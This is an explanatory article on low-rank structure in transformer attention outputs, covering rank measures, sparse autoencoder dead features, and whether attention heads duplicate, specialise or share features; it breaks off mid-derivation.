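# Low-rank structure in transformer activations and how attention heads divide labour

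## What does an attention head compute, and what does low-rank mean?

The transformer is the neural-network design behind most large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. A transformer works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers alternate between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token's information separately. Each attention layer consists of many small units called attention heads, which run in parallel, and the layer adds their outputs together.

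Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that these sums vary mostly within a subspace smaller than the space the model provides. This could mean that heads duplicate one another, that they share features, or that each has a narrow job. Choosing between these readings requires an exact account of what a head does and some care with the term "low-rank", which covers several different quantities and at least two unrelated phenomena.

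### One head, step by step

One example is Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 32 layers and 32 attention heads in each layer (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). It represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers, a length called the model dimension, or d_model.

The residual stream is the vector at each token position. It starts as a learned embedding of the token, and every layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds its result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

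In Llama-3.1-8B, a head working on the token at position i multiplies that token's residual stream by a query matrix, which turns 4,096 numbers into a query of 128. Two other matrices turn the residual stream at each position j into a key and a value, also of 128 numbers each. This length is the head width, d_head, and it equals 4,096 divided by the 32 heads in each layer. Vaswani and colleagues set the width by the same division in the first transformer (512 dimensions, 8 heads, 64 numbers per head), so that many narrow heads would take about as much computation as one wide head.

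The head then scores each position j by taking the dot product of the query at i with the key at j and dividing by the square root of the head width, about 11.3. The division keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of queries and keys were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance 128, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores so large would leave the next step, the softmax, with almost no gradient to learn from. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, giving positive weights that sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A language model that predicts the next token also masks every position after i, giving it a weight of zero. The weights for all pairs of positions form the attention pattern, a table with one row and one column per token.

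Finally, the head uses these weights to average the value vectors, which gives another vector of 128 numbers. It multiplies this vector by its output matrix to get back to 4,096 numbers, then adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

The four matrices work in pairs. Queries and keys affect the head's output only through their dot product, so the query and key matrices together form one object, the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what information the head moves and where in the residual stream that information is written. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two circuits are separable, because the head's output is a linear function of the tokens' vectors when the attention pattern is held fixed.

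Because the QK and OV circuits are separate, a head that raises the probability of correct phrases can also raise the probability of wrong ones. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports this in small one-layer models. Suppose a head helps to predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit makes "keep" raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

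### The layer's output is a sum, and each term has a ceiling

Vaswani and colleagues described the end of an attention layer as a concatenation. Place the 32 averaged value vectors side by side to get one long vector Z (the concatenated head outputs), then multiply Z by one large output matrix W to get the attention output O. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as letting each head act alone. Cut W into 32 horizontal slices, one for each head's 128 numbers, and the product becomes

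O = ZW = Z₁W₁ + Z₂W₂ + … + Z₃₂W₃₂.

Each slice has 128 rows. For any text, a head's contribution is a linear combination of those rows, so it lies in a subspace of at most 128 of the 4,096 dimensions. Training cannot raise this limit, which is set by the head's width, d_head.

The limit of 128 directions per head does not by itself make the layer low-rank. The layer has 32 heads, and 32 times 128 is 4,096, the full width of the residual stream. If every head wrote to its own 128 directions, the layer could fill the whole stream. Any shared direction brings the total below 4,096.

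Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so each group of four query heads uses the same keys and values. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) proposed this arrangement, called grouped-query attention, to reduce the memory traffic that slows text generation. The heads in a group still have separate query matrices, and the formulas in *TransMLA* (2025) show that the layer computes a separate output for each query head and sums them all. The four heads therefore have the same information available from each token, but they can attend to different tokens and produce outputs in different directions. Sharing keys and values also does not lower the maximum rank of the layer's output, because different attention patterns produce different mixtures of the same values.

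Adding the heads together also makes each head's contribution harder to identify. Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, argues that the individual contributions can't be recovered from their sum. This is true if only O is known. Many different contributions could add up to the same O, just as 2 + 3 and 1 + 4 both make 5, so a measurement of O alone can't determine how the heads divide the labour. A researcher who also has the weights can recover every head's part if W is square and invertible, because multiplying O by the inverse of W gives back Z.

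### Activations as a cloud of points

To measure how many dimensions a layer uses, researchers run the model over a large body of text and record the layer's output at every token. These outputs form a matrix with one row per token and one column per dimension. Wang and colleagues collected ten million rows for each kind of activation.

They then centred the matrix by subtracting each column's average from its entries. Without this step, a constant offset shared by all tokens would look like a large and important direction, even though it doesn't distinguish one token from another.

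Each row is now a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and together the rows form a cloud around the origin. The singular value decomposition describes the cloud's shape by finding the direction along which the points spread most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on through the remaining dimensions. Each direction has a singular value, σ, that measures the spread along it. For centred data, σ divided by the square root of the number of rows is the standard deviation along that direction, and σ² is proportional to the variance. A ball-shaped cloud has equal singular values, while a pancake-shaped cloud in three dimensions has two large ones and one small one.

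### Four ways to count dimensions

The exact rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values that are not zero. By this measure a pancake has three dimensions, because it has some thickness. Exact rank is nearly useless for measured activations, which always have a little spread in every direction the architecture allows. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, call it ill-posed, because a tiny change to a matrix can change its rank. A common repair is to count only the singular values above some threshold, but the result then depends on the threshold.

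The effective rank avoids a cut-off. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, introduced it in 2007 for signal processing. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all, so that the results p₁, p₂, … add up to 1 like probabilities. Take their entropy, which is large when the shares are even and small when a few dominate, and exponentiate:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ).

The effective rank is at least 1 and at most the exact rank, which it reaches only when all the non-zero singular values are equal. Roy and Vetterli give the example of two strongly correlated Gaussian variables. The variables' covariance matrix has exact rank 2, but its effective rank is slightly above 1 because nearly all the spread lies along one line. Del Giudice (2020) describes all such measures as the number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance that would be equivalent to the data.

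The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It expresses the total variance in units of the variance along the strongest direction. The fourth measure, commonly used in data analysis, is the number of directions needed to reach 99% of the total variance, counting from the highest-variance direction down.

These measures can differ considerably. For example, suppose a matrix has singular values 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.1. They sum to 2.2, so their shares are 0.455, 0.455, 0.045 and 0.045. The entropy of these shares is 0.998, which gives an effective rank of about 2.7. The squared singular values sum to 2.02, which is also the stable rank because the largest square is 1. The first two directions account for 2/2.02 of the variance, or just over 99%. The last column of the table gives the same measures for a long sequence of singular values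 in which each is half the one before. Ipsen and Saibaba work out the stable rank for this case.

| Measure | Computed from | 1, 1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1, ½, ¼, ⅛, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | Count of non-zero singular values | 4 | As many as there are |
| Effective rank | Entropy of the singular values' shares | 2.7 | About 4 |
| Stable rank | Sum of squares over largest square | 2.02 | About 1.33 |
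| Directions for 99% of variance | Running total of squares | 2 | 4 |

Most of the disagreement in the first example comes from squaring. A direction with a tenth of another's spread counts a tenth as much in the effective rank's shares, but a hundredth as much once the values are squared. So one group could correctly report that the activations occupy 68% of the space (2.7 out of 4), and another that the same activations occupy 50%.

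A single very strong direction can also dominate the stable rank. With singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 1.03. Removing the strong direction raises it to 3, even though the matrix becomes smaller. The effective rank also rises, but less sharply, from 2.2 to 3. Ipsen and Saibaba also show that multiplying by an invertible matrix, which never changes the exact rank, can move the stable rank all the way to its maximum or minimum. In attention, O is Z multiplied by the output matrix, so Z and O can have very different spectra even if that matrix is invertible.

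The names are also confusing. Rudelson and Vershynin, in *Sampling from large matrices*, used "numerical rank" for what most authors now call the stable rank, and Ipsen and Saibaba note that it is also called "effective rank". A figure for the dimensionality of activations is therefore hard to interpret without the name and formula of the measure used.

### Dimensions are not features

All four measures count directions of variation, but we can't infer from that count how many things a layer represents.

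Interpretability researchers use "feature" to mean a property of the input that a network represents, such as a word being plural or a passage being in French. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition, but a common working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. At most 100 directions can be mutually perpendicular in a space of 100 dimensions, so the space could hold at most 100 features if their directions had to be perpendicular.

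*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks can exceed that limit. The networks were trained to compress features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. In one case, they had to fit five features into two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, placed them at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two by letting their directions overlap. Overlap causes interference, because an active feature looks like weak activity in the features it overlaps with. But rare features are seldom active at the same time, and a non-linear step at the output (a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero) can filter out much of the interference. Networks without the non-linear step never stored more features than they had dimensions.

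Storing more features than there are dimensions is superposition. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results carry over to real ones. Still, they are enough to block the inference from few dimensions to few features: an attention layer whose outputs fill half the residual stream could carry more features than the stream has dimensions. (Attention superposition is a separate hypothesis, about computations spread over several heads.)

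### Comparing the subspaces of two heads

If overlap between heads can lower the rank of their sum, we need a way to measure it. The standard measure is the set of principal angles between two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, except that each new vector must be perpendicular to those already chosen from its own subspace. This continues until the dimensions are used up, so two 128-dimensional subspaces have 128 principal angles.

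For example, two distinct planes through the origin in three-dimensional space meet in a line. A vector along that line lies in both planes, so the first principal angle is always zero. The second is the angle between the planes, which is 90 degrees for a floor and a wall, and 60 degrees for a floor and a steep ramp.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) combines the angles into a single number by adding up their squared cosines. Identical planes score 2, the floor and the ramp score 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and the floor and the wall score 1. If two subspaces share some directions and are otherwise perpendicular, the sum equals the number of shared directions.

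Subspaces overlap by chance, so a raw score should be compared with a baseline. The expected score for two random subspaces of the same dimension is that dimension squared, divided by the dimension of the whole space. Two random planes in three dimensions score 4/3 on average, so the floor and the wall overlap less than chance would predict, even though they share a line. The baseline for two heads in Llama-3.1-8B is 128²/4,096, or 4 out of a possible 128. Yamagiwa and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, an older model with 768 dimensions and heads of width 64, for which the baseline is about 5.3 out of 64.

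Their measure uses only the subspace that a head's weight matrix spans, not how strongly the matrix stretches each direction within it. It therefore measures where a head can write. The head's output on real text also depends on the values it receives and the attention pattern it applies, so two heads that can write to the same subspace may put most of their output in different parts of it.

### Two other things called low rank

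Many papers on efficient transformers study low-rank attention patterns, where the matrix is the tokens-by-tokens table of attention weights. This matrix has low rank when many positions distribute their attention in similar ways. In the extreme case, every token attends only to the first token, and the pattern has rank 1.

Within a single text, a low-rank attention pattern limits the head's output. If the pattern has rank 1, every position receives the same vector. But an activation matrix pools tokens from many texts. Each text has a different first part and so produces a different vector, and together these vectors can span all 128 of the head's dimensions. Conversely, if every token attends only to itself, the pattern has the highest possible rank, but the outputs still occupy few dimensions if the value vectors do.

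The other phenomenon is rank collapse with depth. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) studied networks made only of attention layers, without MLPs or the residual connections that add each layer's output to its input. They proved that the token representations in such a network become identical as depth grows, provided the weights are not too large. Tokens with similar representations get similar attention scores, so every position computes nearly the same average, and the representations become more alike. In their bound, each layer roughly cubes the distance from complete uniformity. If the constant in the bound is at most 1, a distance of 0.5 shrinks to less than one hundred-millionth in three layers.

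Real transformers avoid this collapse, mainly because they have a residual stream. It can carry the original token vectors past every attention layer unchanged, which keeps the tokens distinct. Dong and colleagues showed only that some settings of the weights avoid collapse, and left a tight general bound as an open problem. Cirrincione proves that, for almost every input whose rank is not already full, adding attention's output to the residual stream raises the rank. But the theorem is about exact rank, which a tiny perturbation can raise, so it doesn't rule out tokens becoming nearly identical.

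In collapse with depth, the vectors for the tokens of one text become more alike as they pass through the layers. Wang and colleagues instead measured low rank in the output of a single attention layer, pooled over millions of tokens. That output can have low rank even if every token has a different vector.

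## How few dimensions do attention activations occupy?

In the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, the output of an attention layer has an effective rank of about 2,523, which is 62% of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. This rank is low only compared with the rest of the model, and is still about twenty times the number of dimensions a single head can write to. Wang and colleagues first posted the study in August 2025 as *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces*, and published it under its present title at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

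### Attention outputs compared with the rest of the model

Wang and colleagues recorded the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream at the end of the layer. Most of their ten million vectors of each kind came from layer 15 (counting from zero) of Llama-3.1-8B, run on SlimPajama, an English collection of web pages, code and scientific papers. They discarded the rare vectors whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean, since a few very long vectors can inflate the variance along a few directions. They then repeated the measurement in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen3, and on narrower kinds of text.

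Attention outputs had an effective rank of around 60% of the available dimensions, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, that is roughly 2,500 dimensions compared with 3,700. The effect also appears in GPT-2, which has no grouped-query attention and encodes token positions differently from the newer models, so neither grouped-query attention nor the newer position encoding can be the cause.

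Sampling error is negligible, since the effective rank had a standard deviation of 0.4 across five separate samples of ten million tokens. The paper reports a slightly different rank of 2,506 for the same layer elsewhere, so small differences in set-up evidently affect the rank more than the choice of text sample does, though both effects are small.

The difference between attention activations and the residual stream is less consistent than the headline figures suggest. The table gives effective ranks for the middle layers of several other models, including two from Pythia, a family of open research models. The percentages are shares of each model's width.

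| Model and text | Width | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SlimPajama | 768 | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
| Pythia-160M, SlimPajama | 768 | 434 (57%) | 594 (77%) | 662 (86%) |
| Pythia-2.8B, SlimPajama | 2,560 | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
| Qwen3-4B, SlimPajama | 2,560 | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese text | 4,096 | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |
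| Qwen3-8B, code | 4,096 | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |

Attention outputs have a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in every row. But in Qwen3-4B, and in Qwen3-8B on code, the residual stream has a lower effective rank still, probably because a few very strong directions dominate it. Effective rank measures how evenly the activations' spread is divided among directions, so it falls when some directions are much stronger than the rest, even if the rest are all in use. The residual stream almost certainly still includes the directions that attention writes to, because the attention output is one of its terms.

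The same doubt applies to attention outputs, so it helps to look directly at their smallest singular values. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 74.7% of the attention output's singular values exceed 1% of the largest one, so about 1,000 of its 4,096 directions are nearly unused. Wang and colleagues chose the 1% threshold because it matches the precision of bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Every singular value of the MLP outputs and the residual stream exceeds this threshold.

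### Which directions does the model need?

Variance measures how widely activations spread along a direction, but later layers may not use a high-variance direction and may depend on a low-variance one. Wang and colleagues tested how many directions matter for prediction by removing some and measuring how much the model's predictions worsened.

They projected a layer's activations onto their n strongest singular directions, put the result back into the model in place of the original, and measured the language-modelling loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token. For comparison, they also replaced the activations with zeros, a form of ablation. The score for n directions is

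fraction of loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with n directions) / (loss with zeros − original loss).

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.00, and zeroing the attention output raises it to 2.50. If keeping only n directions gives a loss of 2.005, those directions recover 99% of the layer's contribution.

| Activation | Share of dimensions needed to recover 99% of the loss | Dimensions out of 4,096 |
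|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 39.1% | about 1,600 |
| MLP output | 95.3% | about 3,900 |
| Residual stream | 96.9% | about 3,970 |

The gap between attention outputs and other activations is wider in the number of dimensions needed to predict the next token than in effective rank. About 900 of the attention output's 2,500 effective dimensions add almost nothing to that prediction. For MLP outputs, the model needs more dimensions than the effective rank suggests.

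The comparison also seems fair to the residual stream. Zeroing the stream destroys everything the earlier layers have computed, whereas zeroing one attention output leaves the rest of the stream intact. Zeroing the stream should therefore increase the loss much more, so a permitted shortfall of 1% allows a larger absolute increase in loss for the stream. Even with this larger allowance, the stream needs nearly all its dimensions.

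The minimum is probably below 1,600 dimensions. Wang and colleagues added directions in order of variance, and a set chosen for its effect on the loss could be smaller. But they compressed one site at a time, and errors could build up if every attention layer lost 60% of its dimensions at once. An average over ordinary text can also hide a direction that matters a great deal for a few rare tokens.

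### Queries, keys and values

All these figures describe a whole layer, after the heads' contributions are added together. Wang and colleagues attribute the layer's low rank to overlap between heads, but the vectors inside a single head are also spread unevenly across directions.

The first broad survey of attention activations covered keys. In *Loki*, Singhania, Singh and colleagues (2024) collected keys from 11 models, including several versions of Llama, Mistral and Pythia, on three English datasets. For each head, they used principal component analysis, which finds the same directions as the singular value decomposition of centred data, to count the directions needed to reach 90% of the variance. In the models with 128-dimensional keys, the average was around 80. It barely changed between datasets, and in most models it was lowest in the first layers.

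Their method was designed to reduce the computation needed to generate text. For each new token, it computes rough attention scores from only the leading directions of the keys, keeps the tokens with the highest scores, and computes exact attention over those. In Llama-2-7B, using 32 of the 128 directions to pick a quarter of the tokens raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss; lower is better) from 5.11 to 5.20. Picking a quarter of the tokens with exact scores gave 5.18, so roughly three quarters of the increase came from dropping tokens and the rest from dropping dimensions. In Llama-3-8B, dropping dimensions raised perplexity more, by about 0.09. Even so, 32 directions were enough to find most of the tokens that matter, far fewer than the 80 or so that hold 90% of the variance.

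#### Before and after rotary encoding

Most current models have two versions of each key, one before and one after rotary position encoding. The dot product of a query and a key contains no information about the two tokens' positions in the text unless the model adds it. Rotary position encoding does this by splitting each query and key into pairs of numbers, treating each pair as a point in a plane, and rotating that point by an angle proportional to the token's position. The rate of rotation is different for each pair. After both the query and the key are rotated, their dot product depends on the distance between the tokens.

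Singhania and colleagues measured keys before and after this rotation and found that in most models it raises the number of dimensions they occupy. This is unsurprising, because tokens at different positions turn by different angles. If a pair of numbers varies only along a horizontal line before rotation, the different angles spread that line around the plane, and the pair then varies in two dimensions instead of one. Even a pair that is the same for every token, and so has no variance before rotation, traces a circle afterwards.

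In most models, it made little difference whether the leading directions came from rotated or unrotated keys. In Llama-3-8B, however, directions from unrotated keys worked well, while those from rotated keys raised perplexity from under 6 to more than 10. This is surprising because attention scores use the rotated keys. Singhania and colleagues suggest that the rotated directions reflect which tokens happened to appear at which positions in the sample text, and so work poorly on other text.

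#### Low variance does not mean spare capacity

A more recent measurement gives lower numbers. Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity*, ran Qwen3-0.6B on 200 passages of scientific papers, code and legal text. They found 50 to 60 of a head's 128 dimensions hold 90% of the total for both queries and keys, with slightly fewer for keys. They call this count the effective rank, although it differs from Roy and Vetterli's measure, and take it as a sign of "substantial redundancy".

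Training experiments in the same study suggest that attention heads benefit from having more than the 50 to 60 dimensions it measured. When the same architecture was trained from scratch with queries and keys of 64 numbers instead of 128, perplexity rose from 4.66 to 6.03. It rose only to 4.81 when queries and keys kept all 128 numbers but each used only its 16 largest, with the others set to zero. Different tokens used different numbers, and almost all 128 were in regular use across the text. A few dimensions are therefore nearly enough for each token, but the head works better when different tokens can use different ones.

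The evidence on values is more limited. In *ReasonCACHE*, Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) examined the last layer of Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that in most heads, fewer than half the dimensions account for 90% of the variance in the values. They appear to have analysed each problem separately. The values from one text can't span more dimensions than the text has tokens, and a short word problem may have only about as many tokens as a value vector has dimensions. If values were pooled over millions of tokens, as Wang and colleagues did with layer outputs, they could well occupy more dimensions.

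### Why these percentages cannot be compared

Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) report the smallest figures, in *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training*. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, they report that queries and keys have about 0.1% of the maximum possible rank, and values about 0.5%. These figures seem to contradict Wang and colleagues' 60%, or to suggest that nearly all the dimensions inside a head are unused.

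Most of the difference comes from the measure. Ramasinghe and colleagues used the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It can't be lower than 1, and 0.1% of a 128-dimensional head would be 0.13, so the figures must refer to the queries or keys of a whole layer. Each layer of this model has 8,192 query dimensions, and 0.1% of that is about 8. It has only 1,024 key dimensions, because groups of heads share keys, and 0.1% of that is about 1. A stable rank close to 1 means that one direction is far stronger than all the others combined, but it gives almost no information about how many others are in use.

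That one direction may be the mean activation, since the formula Ramasinghe and colleagues give does not subtract the mean. Xie and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues also describe their calculations without a centring step, whereas Singhania and colleagues used the covariance matrix, which removes the mean. This difference could account for part of the gap between 80 dimensions in one survey of keys and 50 to 60 in the other.

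These measures can give very different results on the same data. Consider a hypothetical head with 128 singular values, each 5% smaller than the one before. Its stable rank is about 10, and its effective rank is about 52. It needs 23 directions to reach 90% of the variance and 45 to reach 99%. Depending on the measure, one could accurately report that the head uses 8%, 41%, 18% or 35% of its dimensions.

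| Activation | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output (Wang and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, middle layer | Effective rank, whole layer | 2,523 of 4,096 |
| Keys (Singhania and colleagues) | 11 models | Directions for 90% of variance, per head | About 80 of 128 |
| Queries and keys (Xie and colleagues) | Qwen3-0.6B | Directions for 90% of squared singular values, per head | 50 to 60 of 128 |
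| Values (Gupta and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B, last layer | Directions for 90% of squared singular values, per head | Under 64 of 128 in most heads |
| Queries and keys (Ramasinghe and colleagues) | Llama 70B | Stable rank, whole layer | About 0.1% of the maximum |
| Values (Ramasinghe and colleagues) | Llama 70B | Stable rank, whole layer | About 0.5% of the maximum |

Comparisons within a single study are much safer. Wang and colleagues applied the same measure to attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, so the contrast between 60% and 90% depends less on the choice of formula than the contrast between 60% and 0.1% does.

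### Dead features in sparse autoencoders

Wang and colleagues were interested in rank because it matters for sparse autoencoders, the small networks that researchers often train on activations to find out which features they contain. A sparse autoencoder has one direction for each candidate feature. It computes a strength for every feature, keeps the strongest few (50 in most of these experiments), and sets the rest to zero. It then approximates the activation as a sum of the chosen directions, weighted by their strengths. The autoencoder has many more features than the activation has dimensions, typically 32,768 features for 4,096 dimensions, because a model in superposition may store more features than it has dimensions.

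Wang and colleagues call an autoencoder feature dead if it doesn't activate once in ten million tokens. In a public collection of autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, the number of dead features was closely related to effective rank, with more dead features where the rank was lower. Attention outputs had many at every layer, and so did the MLP outputs of the last two layers, which also have low rank. When Wang and colleagues trained their own autoencoders with 32,768 features and 64 active at a time, 76% of the features were dead for the attention output of layer 7, compared with 0.06% for the residual stream at the same layer.

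However, effective rank can't fully explain how many features die. With 32 active features, 46% died on the residual stream at layer 15 and only 0.3% at layer 23, although the two layers have almost the same effective rank (3,611 and 3,634).

Low-rank activations may kill features because training normally starts with each feature pointing in a random direction in all 4,096 dimensions. Suppose the activations lie mostly in a subspace of 768 dimensions. A random direction has on average 768/4,096, or 19%, of its squared length inside that subspace, so it responds to a typical activation less than half as strongly as a direction lying entirely within it. Some features happen to be among the strongest 50 early on. Training turns them towards the data, which strengthens their responses, so they are selected more often. A feature that is never selected contributes nothing to the reconstruction,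 so it receives no gradient and keeps its initial direction. This account fits the evidence, but Wang and colleagues regard the causal mechanism as unresolved and name both competition between features and the dynamics of optimisation as candidates.

Their remedy, active subspace initialisation, changes only the starting point:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of a sample of centred activations.
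2. Keep the strongest directions, 768 of them in most experiments.
3. Project every random feature onto the subspace that these directions span.
4. Train as usual, leaving the features free to move out of the subspace.

This cut the number of dead features from about 16,100 to 4, out of 32,768, on the attention output of layer 15. An established alternative, an extra loss term that pushes dead features back into use, left 55 dead and rebuilt the activations slightly less accurately. Two control experiments suggest that the benefit comes from the geometry. Starting the features in a random subspace of the same size gave worse results than no restriction, and the method helped little on the residual stream, which is close to full rank.

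The best-known result, a drop from 87% dead features to below 1%, comes from autoencoders with about a million features. At that size, initialisation alone still left many features dead, more than the extra loss term did. The figure fell below 1% only when Wang and colleagues also changed the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) from the usual Adam to SparseAdam. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients for every feature and goes on applying it while the feature is inactive, which can push the feature in the wrong direction. SparseAdam updates a feature only when it is active.

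At layer 7, where the effective rank is lower, the method left about 5,300 of 32,768 features dead, compared with 98 under the extra loss term. It also fails when training begins with many active features and gradually reduces the number, because the features drift out of the active subspace before the competition becomes tight.

Nearly all of the layer-15 autoencoder's 32,768 features are alive, which gives about 13 for every effective dimension of the attention output. Superposition would predict this surplus, but the surplus is weak evidence for superposition because the autoencoder was designed to have that many features. Wang and colleagues say that the success of such methods does not directly test the hypothesis. Hardly any live feature pointed even slightly into the weak directions outside the active subspace, regardless of how the autoencoder was initialized. Either those directions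 hold no features of their own, or the signals there are too faint for an autoencoder to learn.

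## Which divisions of labour would produce the same low rank?

An attention layer's output can have low rank because the heads repeat one another, because they write different signals into the same directions, or because each head uses only a few of its dimensions. All three can produce the same output, so telling them apart requires measurements on individual heads.

### The three explanations

Under the redundancy explanation, some heads' outputs are linear functions of other heads' outputs. The layer then carries fewer independent signals than it has room for, and the model could drop the redundant heads if the others produced larger outputs. Training may encourage this redundancy. *Flag Varieties* (2026) describes a simplified model in which weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, can favour redundant heads.

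Under the shared-features explanation, heads carry different signals but write them into common directions. Each feature of the layer's output depends on several heads, and each head contributes to several features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes from its interpretability team, describes a toy version. The team invented five heads, each with its own attention pattern and OV circuit, and trained a model to reproduce their joint effect with only two heads. The model learned how to blend the five patterns into two, and had to blend the five OV circuits in the same proportions. The resulting geometry looked much like that of features in superposition. The effect mostly disappeared when the OV circuits were dense, with few zero entries.

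Under the specialisation explanation, each head performs one function, and that function needs few dimensions. Both parts are necessary, because a specialised head can still need many dimensions. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, note that a rule such as "keep … in mind" needs only one output dimension. Induction, in which a head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, needs many, because the copied token could be almost anything. They looked for a gap between behaviours that need few dimensions and those that need many in an 18-layer model, but found a continuum.

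### One output, three ways to produce it

Consider a layer with a residual stream of four dimensions and two heads of width 2. One direction in the stream raises the probability of "mind", another raises the probability of "bay", and the other two are idle. After "keep … in", the layer should write one unit in the "mind" direction. After "keep … at", it should write one unit in the "bay" direction. In all other contexts it should write nothing. The heads could divide this work in three ways:

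- **Duplicates.** An earlier layer has already worked out the right word. Both heads copy that information, each at half strength.
- **Narrow specialists.** Head 1 attends from "in" back to "keep" and writes "mind". Head 2 attends from "at" back to "keep" and writes "bay".
- **Shared features.** Head 1 attends to the current token, and writes "mind" at "in" and "bay" at "at", whether or not "keep" came earlier. Head 2 attends to "keep" if it is there, and then writes nothing. If "keep" is absent, head 2 attends to the current token and cancels what head 1 wrote.

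Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) worked out the shared-features solution for a two-head model trained on abstract rules of the same form. A single head handling both phrases would also raise the probability of "keep … in bay", and the shared-features solution avoids this. The models the team trained were messier, with each head taking a subset of the rules. The team was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description of the example.

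In the table, each cell gives head 1's contribution and then head 2's.

| Text so far | Direction | Duplicates | Narrow specialists | Shared features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | "mind" | ½ + ½ | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| keep … at | "bay" | ½ + ½ | 0 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| in, without keep | "mind" | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 1 − 1 | 0 |
| at, without keep | "bay" | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 1 − 1 | 0 |
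| anything else | either | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 |

The attention output O is identical in all three cases, so neither its rank, which is 2, nor any other statistic computed from O can distinguish them.

The cases do differ in Z, the concatenated head outputs, which has four numbers per token, two from each head. With duplicates, each head has rank 2, but head 2's numbers repeat head 1's, so Z also has rank 2. With narrow specialists, each head has rank 1 and Z has rank 2. With shared features, each head has rank 2 and Z has rank 4, because only head 2's signals depend on whether "keep" is present. The output matrix then maps these four signals onto a plane.

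### Removing and predicting heads

Removing head 2 has a different effect in each case. With duplicates, the output halves, and doubling head 1's output restores it exactly. With specialists, the layer can no longer handle "keep … at bay" but handles "keep … in mind" as well as before. With shared features, both rules break, because the layer now promotes "mind" after every "in" and "bay" after every "at". Rescaling head 1 can't repair this, since its output is the same with and without "keep".

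Removing both heads adds information. Suppose we measure damage as the squared error in the output, added up over the five contexts in the table:

- With duplicates, removing either head costs nothing after rescaling, but removing both costs 2.
- With specialists, each head costs 1 and the pair costs 2, so the losses add up.
- With shared features, removing head 1 costs 4, removing head 2 costs 2, and removing both costs only 2. Head 2's corrections do harm when there is nothing to correct, so the layer does better with neither head than with head 2 alone.

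Another test is to predict one head's output from the other's by linear regression. If the five contexts are equally common, head 1's output explains all the variance in head 2's when the heads are duplicates, about 6% when they are specialists, and about 38% when they have shared features. The heads with shared features partly predict each other because both respond to the current token, but neither can replace the other.

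*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this test to queries, keys and values in real models. It argues that one head can predict another in the same layer only if their weight subspaces overlap. That is true if the prediction has to work for every possible input, but real activations are correlated, so two heads that read from different directions may still receive related signals and predict each other fairly well.

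### Where the missing dimensions go

For a layer with H heads, where H times d_head equals d_model, let r₁, r₂, … be the ranks of the individual heads' parts of Z. Then

d_model − rank(O) = Σ(d_head − rₕ) + (Σrₕ − rank(O)).

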